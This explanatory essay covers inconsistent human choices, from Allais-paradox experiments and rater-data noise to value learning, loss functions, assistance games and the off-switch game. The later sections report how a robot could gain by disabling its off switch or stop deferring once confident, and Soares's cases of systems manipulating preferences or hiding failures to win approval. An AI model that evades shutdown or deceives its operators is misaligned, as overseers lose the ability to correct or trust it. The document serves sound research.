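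Savage's reasoning persuaded him, but it might not have persuaded other people. In the 1960s Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business people gambles like Allais's, had them read arguments for both patterns of choice, and then interviewed them. During the interviews they moved towards Savage's view. The weakness of this design, according to Mongin (2019), is that people may take an interviewer's explanations as advice.

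Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky therefore left out the interview in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). Their 29 participants chose between the gambles, read an argument against their choices, and chose again. Those who had broken Savage's principle read his reasoning, and those who had followed it read Allais's case for breaking it. Afterwards, breaking the principle was still the most common pattern. By the test of reflection, many of these choices weren't errors. But the study was small and the gambles were hypothetical. Slovic and Tversky also went back to describing the gambles by their odds alone, which Mongin thinks could have affected the final choices.

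When economists repeated the test about fifty years later with 147 people and real money, roughly 41% broke the principle. The share was about the same after participants read an argument against their choices, because people switched in both directions. Of the 60 who had broken the principle, 32 came to follow it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had followed it, 31, more than a third, came to break it in the way Allais defended after reading his. An analyst therefore can't assume that people have thought through their choices just because those choices are consistent.

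### Revising the choice or the principle

An experimenter's argument may pressure people. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) reduced this problem by confronting people with principles they had already accepted.

Their 110 participants were mostly students at Ohio State University. Each participant first saw six principles of choice, explained with coloured circles, and decided whether to have each one applied automatically to her choices. If she accepted transitivity, for example, and took A over B and B over C, she would get A rather than C. If she rejected it, she would choose between A and C herself. Her decision could affect her payment, so she had a reason to accept only principles she agreed with. The researchers also offered each principle in reverse, such as one that gives C over A in the same situation, to catch people who would agree to anything. Participants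 accepted the real principles about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10% of the time.

They then chose between lotteries in 33 questions, which the researchers had taken from earlier studies because people's answers to them often broke the principles. Participants who had accepted a principle broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had rejected it, a difference that could be due to chance. Finally, the researchers showed each participant every conflict between their choices and a principle they had accepted. Participants could change their choices, drop the principle, do both, or change nothing.

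| Principle | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Dropped the principle | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same answer to the same question | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Adding an option doesn't change which of two others is better | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence (the principle Savage broke) | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the lottery with better odds throughout | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
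| All six principles | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Reversed principles | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

The remaining participants did both, or changed their choices in a way that left a conflict.

The first row supports treating conflicting answers to one question as error. People usually brought their answers into line, and nobody gave up the principle that the answers should match. The support is weaker for independence, where people changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the principle, but almost half did neither.

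People can leave a conflict alone without endorsing it. Hardly anybody wants worse odds throughout, yet people left nearly half of those conflicts alone, so some of them probably hadn't understood the problem. Others may have been tired. In a version where turning down a principle cost $1, people had more conflicts to review, and the share they left alone rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last.

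In a second experiment, some of the people who changed their choices may have been deferring to a rule or confused. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested independence online with 500 people. When choices conflicted with the real principle, 31% changed their choices and 24% dropped the principle. With the reversed principle, which makes no sense, the figures were 31% and 22%. Participants who scored below average on short puzzles with tempting wrong answers changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped independence (36% against 17%). Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. The laboratory participants were better at telling real principles from reversed ones, but the online group is probably more like the people who rate AI responses for a living.

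In their 2019 working paper, Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that most of the violations in their sample were mistakes. In the published version, they claimed only that violations can be mistakes and that it will take much more work to find out when they are.

Their experiment also wasn't designed to show in which direction people revise. An analyst would need to know this, because someone who agrees that her choices shouldn't form a cycle hasn't yet said which one she would give up. The flat-hunter could remove the cycle by reversing any one of her three preferences, and each reversal would leave her with a different favourite flat.

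### When there may be nothing to recover

So far, the method has assumed that people have settled preferences that they can discover through reflection. But people can also give conflicting answers because their preferences change with the setting, because they form a preference only when asked, or because they have no opinion.

The simplest case is a mistaken choice. A diner who wants soup but misreads the menu and orders a burger will say she made a mistake when she sees her plate. A commuter whose preference depends on the setting can explain why she chose differently when it rained.

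A problem by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which also appears in the textbook chapter *Laboratory Experiments*, suggests that some preferences form during questioning. A disease will kill 600 people unless officials act. One programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everybody. When the question described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% of people chose the certain programme. When it described them as deaths, 22% did. Kahneman and Tversky reported that people who reread both versions often still wanted to play safe in the first and gamble in the second, while also wanting to answer both the same way. Such people may have had no earlier preference for the wording to distort. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Slovic and Lichtenstein likewise attribute conflicts between choosing gambles and pricing them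 to differences in how people process the two questions.

The last possibility is a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. Converse found many such answers in his political interviews, and they don't predict what people do. Someone who has never heard of a proposed law may still tell a pollster she supports it, to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant.

In principle, the four can be told apart by asking again:

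| Source of the conflict | Same question again | Different setting or wording | After seeing the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error about a preference | Mostly the same answer | Mostly the same answer | She withdraws the mistake |
| Preference that depends on the setting | Same answer in the same setting | Changes with the setting | She keeps both and explains why |
| Preference formed by the question | Often the same answer | Changes with the wording | She wavers, or follows the latest wording |
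| Non-attitude | Close to random | Close to random | She has no reason to keep either |

Real answers are less tidy than this. The second and third rows differ mainly in whether the feature that changed her answer ought to matter, which an analyst has to judge. Rain seems a good reason to take the bus, and few people would call the word "deaths" a good reason to gamble with lives. Many cases are less clear. The patient who hesitated at a 10% mortality rate, for example, might say the word "mortality" made her take the risk seriously for the first time.

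### Ratings that may have no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues tried to sort people's ratings of AI in a similar way, into non-attitudes (answers from people who have no real opinion), preferences constructed on the spot, measurement faults and genuine preferences. They argue that developers should identify which kind they have before combining ratings. They propose testing whether a person gives the same rating on another day, when the wording changes, when the order of presentation changes, and across different questions about the same value.

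The first test used PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. The researchers looked at pairs of almost identical exchanges rated by the same person. In 136 of 683 pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. They narrowed these down to 44 cases in which someone rated exactly the same exchange more than once, and classified each by hand.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
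|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A reply to "Hello" gets 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model gets 87 and 54 |
| Measurement fault | 4 | A reply that only repeats the question gets 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good gets 63 and 85 |

The 57% share of non-attitudes applies only to these 44 conflicts, which the researchers selected because the scores differed, so it can't be used to estimate how many of PRISM's ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depended on the content of the exchange. A conflict over a greeting counted as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about. That is sensible, but it isn't independent evidence of what the raters were thinking.

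The second test used PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning in different words, and in 16.7% of cases the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request in more technical language. In four other pairs, one request was more harmful than the other, but in 7.9% of answers people rated the less harmful one more than 15 points higher. The evidence from wording is therefore stronger than the evidence from greetings, though it comes from very few requests.

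Carelessness could explain much of this inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently, and that they vary with the wording and the kind of content. This is only partly convincing, because someone can pass an attention check and still rush through rating a greeting, and rushing would also cause more conflicts on dull exchanges than on interesting ones. The cause matters to a developer because higher pay and clearer instructions may reduce carelessness but won't help when raters have no opinion to report.

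A defender of existing methods could also say that a richer noise model, with separate error rates for each person and question, would account for these patterns. The researchers answer that such a model still treats all ratings as more or less noisy versions of a preference, when a non-attitude contains no information about values and a constructed preference contains some only as long as the wording stays fixed. The researchers also find that more inconsistent raters tended to judge content less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

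They leave other objections open. They don't know how common these problems are in other collections, or whether removing the suspect ratings would produce better models. Repeating questions costs money, but they think repeating even a small sample would help. Human ratings may also matter less as developers train more on tasks with checkable answers, but people will still have to judge what is safe or acceptable.

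Consistency tests also miss differences in how raters interpret a question. One rater may understand "helpful" as informative and another as comforting, and each may apply her own meaning consistently. Both would pass every test of stability, but a reward model trained on their ratings would conflate the two meanings. To discover the difference, a developer has to ask raters what they took the word to mean.

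### Ranking only where choices agree

Economists have had a version of this dispute since they began recommending policies based on people's mistakes. If someone's choices depend on the wording of a form, an official can't simply give her what she chooses. B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious solution in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They describe each choice by the options available and by the conditions around it, such as the wording, the default or the time of day. Under their rule, option x ranks above option y if

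she never chooses y when x is also available, in any admissible choice.

If the woman at the lunch counter sometimes picks the soup and sometimes the burger, the rule doesn't rank either above the other. If the cafeteria also always has a plain salad that she would never choose, the rule ranks the salad below both.

The ranking can't contain a cycle as long as it also covers choices from larger sets. Suppose A ranked above B, B above C and C above A. The flat-hunter must take one flat when offered all three. If she takes A, she has chosen A when C was available, so C can't rank above A. The same argument works whichever flat she takes. The rule therefore always leaves at least one option that no other option ranks above, and it requires no assumptions about what goes on in her mind.

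Its strictness is also a weakness. If the woman ordered soup 99 times and a burger once by pressing the wrong button, the two dishes would be unranked. Bernheim and Rangel address this by counting only "admissible" choices. An analyst may exclude a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood it, for example because she hadn't noticed an option. But this evidence has to come from outside the choice, and the more choices the analyst excludes, the more the ranking depends on the analyst's view of error.

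A default pension contribution is a hard case for the rule. In a 2001 study of one American company, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that far more new employees joined the pension plan when the company enrolled them automatically, and that most of those enrolled this way kept the default contribution of 3% of pay. Suppose an employee earning $50,000 would accept any default from 3% to 10%, but would switch away from any other. The rule ranks every rate in that range above every rate outside it, but leaves the rates inside it unranked. The employer therefore can't use the rule to choose between a default that saves her $1,500 a year and one that saves her $5,000.

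A supporter can reply that this honestly describes what her choices show and still rules out a default of 0% or 20%. More evidence may also narrow the range. If she threw away the letter about the 3% default unopened, the analyst can exclude that choice. The decision is harder if she read the letter, meant to change the rate and never filled in the form. Filling it in may have taken more effort than the change was worth to her, or she may have put it off in a way that she regrets. Goldin and Reck (2018) call this kind of doubt "normative ambiguity" in *Rationalizations and mistakes*. The rule can't resolve it, because someone has to decide whether procrastination makes a choice inadmissible.

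### The rational person inside

Many economists go further than Bernheim and Rangel and try to work out what the employee would choose if nothing distorted her judgement. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe good decisions as those people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. An economist taking this approach might estimate that she would save 8% under those conditions, and recommend that rate as the default.

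Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden call this "preference purification" in a 2016 paper. They object that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Removing the faults is supposed to reveal the agent's consistent preferences, but psychology offers no evidence that such an agent exists. They imagine someone who takes whichever dessert the cafeteria displays first. Even with unlimited knowledge, intelligence and self-control, she might still be more attracted to the first dessert. Her desire would not depend on any false belief or bad reasoning that an economist could remove.

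The same could happen with the pension. With all the facts and a free afternoon to think, the employee might settle on 5% after looking at what she would lose from each month's pay, or on 9% after looking at her income in retirement. Both ways of looking at the decision are accurate, and an economist who reports 8% as her true preference has probably chosen a way for her. Savage's case supports the objection, since he had full information over lunch and still needed to favour one way of seeing the gambles before his preferences became consistent.

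But the critics also have to explain the employee who opens her first pension statement and says, "I thought I was saving 10%." Nearly everyone, including her, would call that a mistake and want the employer to fix it. The objection to the inner rational agent would go too far if it also ruled out this correction.

An analyst can correct an employee's false belief about a contribution rate without supposing that the employee has complete and consistent underlying preferences. The critics claim only that more than one answer may remain after all such corrections. This puts them closer to Bernheim and Rangel, who would also leave those answers unranked, than to the economist who reports 8%.

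The employer still has to put some default rate on the form. In later work, Sugden argues that economists should give people the opportunity to choose what they want instead of trying to satisfy preferences they may not have. For a pension, this would mean plain information and a rate that employees can change with one click. This works well for people who look at the form, but an employee who never does will keep the default for thirty years. The employer could require everyone to pick a rate before starting work, but the form would still have to show either the lost pay or the retirement income first.

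## How the stated goal decides the treatment

The employer could choose a default rate more easily if somebody had said what the default was for. If it should match what most employees would pick anyway, their past choices are enough to set it. Those choices are only part of the evidence if the default should give employees enough to live on at 75. The same is true of a machine that orders lunch, whose builder can tell it what the orders are for.

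### Four instructions for one record

The woman ordered soup 57 times out of 60 from her desk and 13 times out of 40 at the counter. Suppose the builder tells the machine to order what she would have ordered. The machine then has to take the setting into account, ordering soup when she would be at her desk and a burger when she would be at the counter. This matches 57 + 27 = 84 of the 100 recorded orders. It doesn't matter for this goal whether the burgers were mistakes, because the machine is only copying her, which Christiano said can't improve on a person's decisions.

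Suppose instead that the cafeteria accepts only standing orders, and the builder asks for the one that best matches her recorded choices. The machine can no longer vary the dish by setting, so it combines all 100 orders. Soup every day matches 70 of them. Picking at random each day, with a 70% chance of soup, would match 58% on average (0.7² + 0.3²). The best standing order depends on where she happened to order. If she had the same habits but placed 20 orders from her desk and 80 at the counter, she would have chosen about 45 soups and 55 burgers, and the best standing order would be a burger.

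A third builder tells the machine to follow the one fixed ranking that her choices imperfectly show. If she has such a ranking, some of her orders must be errors. There are 30 errors if she ranks soup first and 70 if she ranks burgers first, so a machine that treats her less frequent choice as the error serves soup. But the best standing order changed when she spent more days at the counter, and a fixed ranking shouldn't. A careful builder would therefore have the machine model her errors separately for each setting, which requires an assumption about where she errs more.

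The last builder wants the machine to order what she would endorse on reflection. The record can't show what that is, so the machine has to find out which setting's orders she stands by, for example by showing her the orders in the afternoon. The experiments on reflection suggest that she may stand by both or be unable to say.

| Instruction | Treatment of the 30 burgers | Order from her desk | Order at the counter |
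|---|---|---|---|
| Order what she would have ordered | Fit them to the setting | Soup | Burger |
| Make the best-matching standing order | Combine them with the soups | Soup | Soup |
| Serve her one fixed ranking | Discard them or model them as errors | Soup | Soup, unless the desk orders were the errors |
| Order what she would endorse | Ask her about them | Whatever she stands by | Whatever she stands by |

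The instruction can settle what the data couldn't because it brings in a premise from outside the data.

### How the penalty picks the answer

Statisticians express such goals as loss functions, which assign a penalty to each possible gap between a guess and what happens. Suppose the woman wants her lunch at noon on 70% of days and at one o'clock on the rest, and the machine must fix one delivery time, m minutes after noon. With squared loss, the average penalty is

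0.7m² + 0.3(60 − m)²,

which is smallest at m = 18, the mean of the times she wants. Lunch then arrives at 12:18, which is wrong every day but never wrong by more than 42 minutes. With zero-one loss, every wrong time costs 1 however wrong it is, so the machine picks the most frequent time, noon, and is wrong on 30% of days.

Log loss applies when the machine states a probability instead of a time. If it gives noon a probability p, the average penalty is

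−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

The average penalty is smallest at p = 0.7, where it equals 0.61. A machine that gives noon a probability of 90% has an average penalty of 0.76, and one that gives noon a probability of 100% has an infinite penalty the first time she eats at one o'clock. Log loss therefore favors the machine that matches the full distribution of her choices.

When a person's choices are inconsistent, a model trained with squared loss predicts their average, and one trained with zero-one loss predicts only the most common choice. Log loss rewards the use of any variable that helps predict the choices, such as the setting in which the person chooses lunch. A developer may use several of these losses without noticing. For example, a reward model trained with log loss preserves a 70/30 split between two answers, but a chatbot trained heavily to maximize that model's scores will give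 the more popular answer nearly every time.

All these penalties compare the machine's output with her recorded behaviour. If the goal is to give her what she wants, the target isn't in the record, and the machine has to weigh what each mistake would cost her. Suppose it gives equal probability to the three readings of her lunches: that her wants change with the setting, that she lapses at the counter, and that she misjudges her hunger in the morning. At the counter, the burger is right under two of these readings, by 0.73 each time. Soup is right only if she lapses, but by 2.94. A machine that minimises the chance of a wrong dish orders the burger. A machine that maximises her expected reward orders soup, which is ahead by

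(2.94 − 0.73 − 0.73) / 3 = 0.49.

This assumes that β is 1 under every reading, so that the leads are on the same scale. A machine with this goal would also gain from asking her.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this goal into a two-player game for a person and a robot, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. Both players receive the same payoff, which the person's reward function determines, but only the person knows that function, so the robot has to infer it from what she does. This avoids the mistake of having the robot adopt the person's wants as its own. A robot that learns that its owner likes coffee in the morning should bring her coffee, not want some itself.

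The game also changes what her choices mean, because she may act to teach the robot. In an example from the paper, a person can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. If she makes what she likes best, she makes two paperclips, and the robot infers that she prefers paperclips and makes 90, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that expects her to teach will infer that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50.

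An analyst who assumed she was only making office supplies would call the staple a small error. Similarly, the woman at the lunch counter might order soup when she wants a burger, because she knows the machine is learning from her. To interpret a choice, a machine needs to know what the person thought the choice was for.

The robot in an assistance game still needs a model of the human's errors. The definition of the game also assumes that the human has a fixed reward function and knows it, which is doubtful for people who form their preferences when asked.

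### Whether to ask someone who makes mistakes

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines how a person's errors affect a robot's reasons to listen to her. In the game, a robot can take an action at once, propose it and let the person switch the robot off, or switch itself off. The action is worth U to her, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The robot wants U to be high but doesn't know what it is. If she always stops harmful actions and allows good ones, proposing the action is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

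Suppose the machine is considering whether to change her lunch order. It thinks the change is worth 2 to her with a probability of 75% and −2 with a probability of 25%. Acting without asking earns an average of 1. Asking earns 1.5 if she never errs, because she blocks the bad changes. If she answers wrongly with probability e, asking earns

0.75 × 2 × (1 − e) − 0.25 × 2 × e = 1.5 − 2e.

When the stakes are equal on both sides, a machine should ask a person before acting only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. If the machine is 75% sure, it should ask only if she errs less than 25% of the time, and if it is 99% sure, only if she errs less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty about what a person wants will defer to her only if she is perfectly rational.

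They also prove a formula for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

gain from asking = σ² × S − |μ| × C.

S is the average rate at which the probability that she allows the action rises with U. C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The formula compares the benefit of learning from her answer with the loss from interruptions unrelated to the action's value. If she follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and μ is 1, the gain is about −0.13 when σ is 1 and 0.21 when σ is 2. So the robot ignores her in the first case and asks her in the second, where it is less confident, although she makes the same errors in both.

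A machine can be right to ignore a person. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. But the result makes it more important how a machine treats inconsistent choices. If it treats the burgers the woman chooses at the counter as lapses, it estimates that she chooses wrongly there 67.5% of the time and has little reason to ask her, whereas a machine that treats them as a change in what she wants has good reason to ask. If the first machine is wrong, it will keep bringing soup and treat her complaints as further errors.

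A robot that is too uncertain about what a person wants will ask her so often that it is of little use, a difficulty that *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes as a fine balance. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Their game also leaves out other sources of information about what the person wants. If the robot has such sources, it may have a reason to disable its off switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

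### The instruction is evidence too

The builder can also make mistakes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects the robot to meet grass and dirt, so she rewards quick arrival and penalises grass. The robot then comes across lava. Her reward function doesn't penalise lava because she never thought of it, so a robot that takes the function literally drives into it.

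The researchers propose that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about the true one, and interpret it in the situation for which the designer wrote it. They assume that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the true reward that a robot following the written function would earn in the designer's test environment. Here β describes how good the designer is at writing reward functions. Since Alice's tests had no lava, a true reward that penalises lava heavily and one that ignores it make her instruction equally likely. The instruction therefore gives the robot no evidence about lava, and the robot knows this.

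Suppose the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that crossing the lava loses 100 points, while going around loses 5 for certain. Crossing then has an expected loss of 10 points, so the robot goes around. The researchers made the robot even more cautious by having it plan for bad outcomes, and in their simulations it avoided the lava that the literal robot drove through.

The lunch instructions have a similar gap. Suppose the builder wrote "match her recorded orders" and tested the machine only on mornings when the woman ordered from her desk. On those mornings, the machine would choose soup whether it was predicting her next order, making a standing order or serving the fixed ranking. The test therefore doesn't show which of these the builder meant, and the machine should check before it applies the instruction at the counter.

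### When noise hides a missing goal

A machine may also misread someone because her goal isn't on its list of possible goals. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had a robot estimate β together with the person's goal, so that a low β could indicate this problem. Scaling up the reward has the same effect on predicted choices as raising β, so they fixed the overall size of the reward weights to give β a definite meaning.

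Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot considered three goals: moving efficiently, staying close to the table and avoiding the laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred that goal with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. They then asked people to keep the coffee away from their own bodies, which wasn't one of the three goals. The robot gave all three almost equal probability and inferred a very low β.

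A low β normally means that someone acts nearly at random, but the robot also inferred a low β from a simulated demonstration that avoided the person's body perfectly. The demonstrator seemed erratic only because none of the goals the robot could attribute to them explained the movement.

The lunch record shows the same effect. If soup's lead over the burger is fixed at 1, the woman's morning orders give a β of 2.94, but all her orders together give 0.85. If she placed 28 orders from her desk and 72 at the counter, her habits would produce about 50 soups and 50 burgers. A model that ignored the setting would then put β at about zero, which means choosing at random, even though her habits are fairly regular.

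In a second study, 12 people pushed the arm to correct its path while it moved. Estimating β made no significant difference when the robot's model included what they were correcting. When the model left it out, a robot with a fixed β treated the pushes as evidence about the goals in its model and changed parts of its behaviour that had been fine. The robot that estimated β did this significantly less.

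Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with a low β could either stop and ask for clarification or ignore the correction and carry on. Ignoring the correction keeps the robot from learning something false, but the robot may still spill coffee on the person who was trying to push the cup away. Treating her correction as noise also discards the best sign that the robot's list of goals is incomplete. Asking takes more time, but it could reveal the missing goal.

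A low β can mean that a goal is missing or that the person doesn't follow the Boltzmann model, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell which. The robot can also fail to detect a missing goal. When people started from a different position, some of their movements away from their bodies also led away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. A longer list of goals makes such coincidences more likely, so the robot needs observations from more varied situations.

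*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses a separate β for each aspect of a task. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may attend closely to the laptop but forget about the distance to people. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop and sets aside what it learned about distance. It then asks the teacher to choose between two paths that differ in how close they come to people, and says what to focus on. In simulations, this recovered people's preferences up to 30.8% better than a standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. But the robot still has to start with a list of aspects that includes the distance to people.

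### What the machine already knows about her

A machine can often recognise an error from what it already knows about the person. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) describes a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If the machine knows that he hates anchovies, the choice looks like a mistake.

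Suppose a shopper takes anchovies 90% of the time when he wants them, and 5% of the time by accident when he wants tuna. If a machine starts with even odds and sees him take anchovies, it concludes that there is a 95% probability he wants them. If it knows how much he dislikes anchovies and starts at 2%, the same choice raises the probability to only 27%. In that case, it should probably ask him which he wants before he pays.

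De Font-Reaulx argues that people's values also explain one another. A woman who gets a flu vaccination probably does so because she doesn't want the flu, and a machine that understands this can predict what she will want in situations it has never seen. Likewise, the woman at the lunch counter may want soup in the morning because she is trying to lower her blood pressure. In that case, a low-salt burger might suit her better than her usual soup. A list of 100 orders doesn't show her reason, though a remark about her doctor might.

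Knowing a person's reasons doesn't settle which of their wants a machine should serve. De Font-Reaulx ends with someone who values smoking only because he wrongly thinks it does little harm. The paper leaves open whether a machine should help him get the cigarettes he wants or follow what he would want if he knew the facts. A machine told to predict his purchases would buy the cigarettes, while one told to do what he would endorse on reflection would at least tell him about the risks first.

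### What developers tell their assistants

Companies that build AI assistants now publish instructions that bear on this choice. The chain of command in OpenAI's Model Spec puts the company's rules first, then those of developers who build products on the model, then users' requests. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it doesn't want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. It argues that if models obeyed only the instructions they judged good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for everybody, which would conflict with the value it places on people's autonomy.

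In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version of the spec, OpenAI also asks its models to work out the user's goals rather than take every request literally, to clarify uncertain details and to give critical feedback. The models should help users make their own best decisions without steering them towards a hidden agenda.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives Anthropic's assistant, Claude, a longer account of the values it should hold. Anthropic treats the document as the final authority on Claude's character and wants all its other guidance to be consistent with it. An article in Lawfare counts at least fourteen competing values that Claude has to weigh, in no particular order. They include people's autonomy and wellbeing, so a person's immediate request can conflict with their deeper interests.

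Suppose the woman tells her assistant in the morning that she wants to eat more soup, then asks it for a burger at the counter. An assistant that followed OpenAI's approach would probably remind her of her plan and then order the burger. One that weighed autonomy against wellbeing might well do the same, since a burger does little harm. The approaches are more likely to differ when the stakes are higher. A chain of command can't show which of her two requests she would endorse on reflection, because both come from the same user, and a list of values to weigh leaves that question to the assistant's judgement.

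### If the instruction is unclear

One could object that instructions are as ambiguous as behaviour. "What she would have ordered" doesn't specify where she would have been. "As well as possible" could refer to any of the loss functions. "On reflection" could mean after a minute or after a year, and with or without her doctor's advice. Writing an instruction is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it. Any intention fits any instruction if the builder writes instructions in an odd enough way.

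This is true if the machine has to work out what the builder really wants. But the builder can instead stipulate a goal, such as "match as many recorded orders as possible", which has a definite answer regardless of what anyone wants. The builder may have chosen the wrong goal, but the machine doesn't have to guess it from behaviour. Ambiguity matters only where different interpretations lead to different actions. The machine can order soup on most mornings without resolving it, and ask the builder about the counter.

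The reply is weaker for reflective endorsement, which nobody can reduce to a count. A builder can specify a procedure for measuring it, such as asking the person a week later with the full record in front of her. But she may care about what she would think after learning more, which the procedure would only approximate.

### If the machine overrules her

A machine that looks for someone's "true" wants may override what she says she wants. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, distinguishes a system that does what its operator means from one that does what she would want with more knowledge and time to think, and he sees dangers in both. A system scored on how well it satisfies her preferences could change those preferences to make them easier to satisfy. A rule against influencing her wouldn't work, since even asking her a question influences her.

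Reflection adds another danger, because a powerful system searching for arguments that a person would approve of afterwards might find ones that persuade her without being sound. Soares worries that such arguments could cause a breakdown or a religious conversion. The person couldn't reliably check the arguments, because being persuaded by one would affect her judgement of whether it was valid.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude's new constitution* reports that some people prefer OpenAI's emphasis on following instructions because they fear that a model with long-term goals could decide to evade human control for the greater good. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi thinks that following the spirit of a request is necessary but doubts that it removes the danger once systems become much more capable.

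Simple obedience also has problems. Soares imagines an operator who asks a machine to take a friend into hiding. The machine abandons the friend, spends the savings on the operator and reports that all is well. The operator approves only because she doesn't know what happened, and a machine that optimizes only for her stated approval has no incentive to tell her.

Builders can reduce the risk by separating what the machine infers from what it may do. It could conclude that the woman probably prefers soup, tell her why, and still order the burger if she insists. This would sometimes let her make a mistake, but it would also protect her when the machine's model of her errors is wrong. Deferring to her must be a rule, because the off-switch result shows that a machine that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring once its uncertainty is low enough.

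She might also want the machine to overrule her sometimes. On a quiet Sunday, she could tell it to order soup all week and ignore whatever she says at the counter. If she then asks for a burger on Wednesday and says she has changed her mind, the machine can't tell whether she has lapsed or really wants something else. She could set a rule beforehand that any change takes effect the next day, so that a mistake either way would mean only one wrong lunch.
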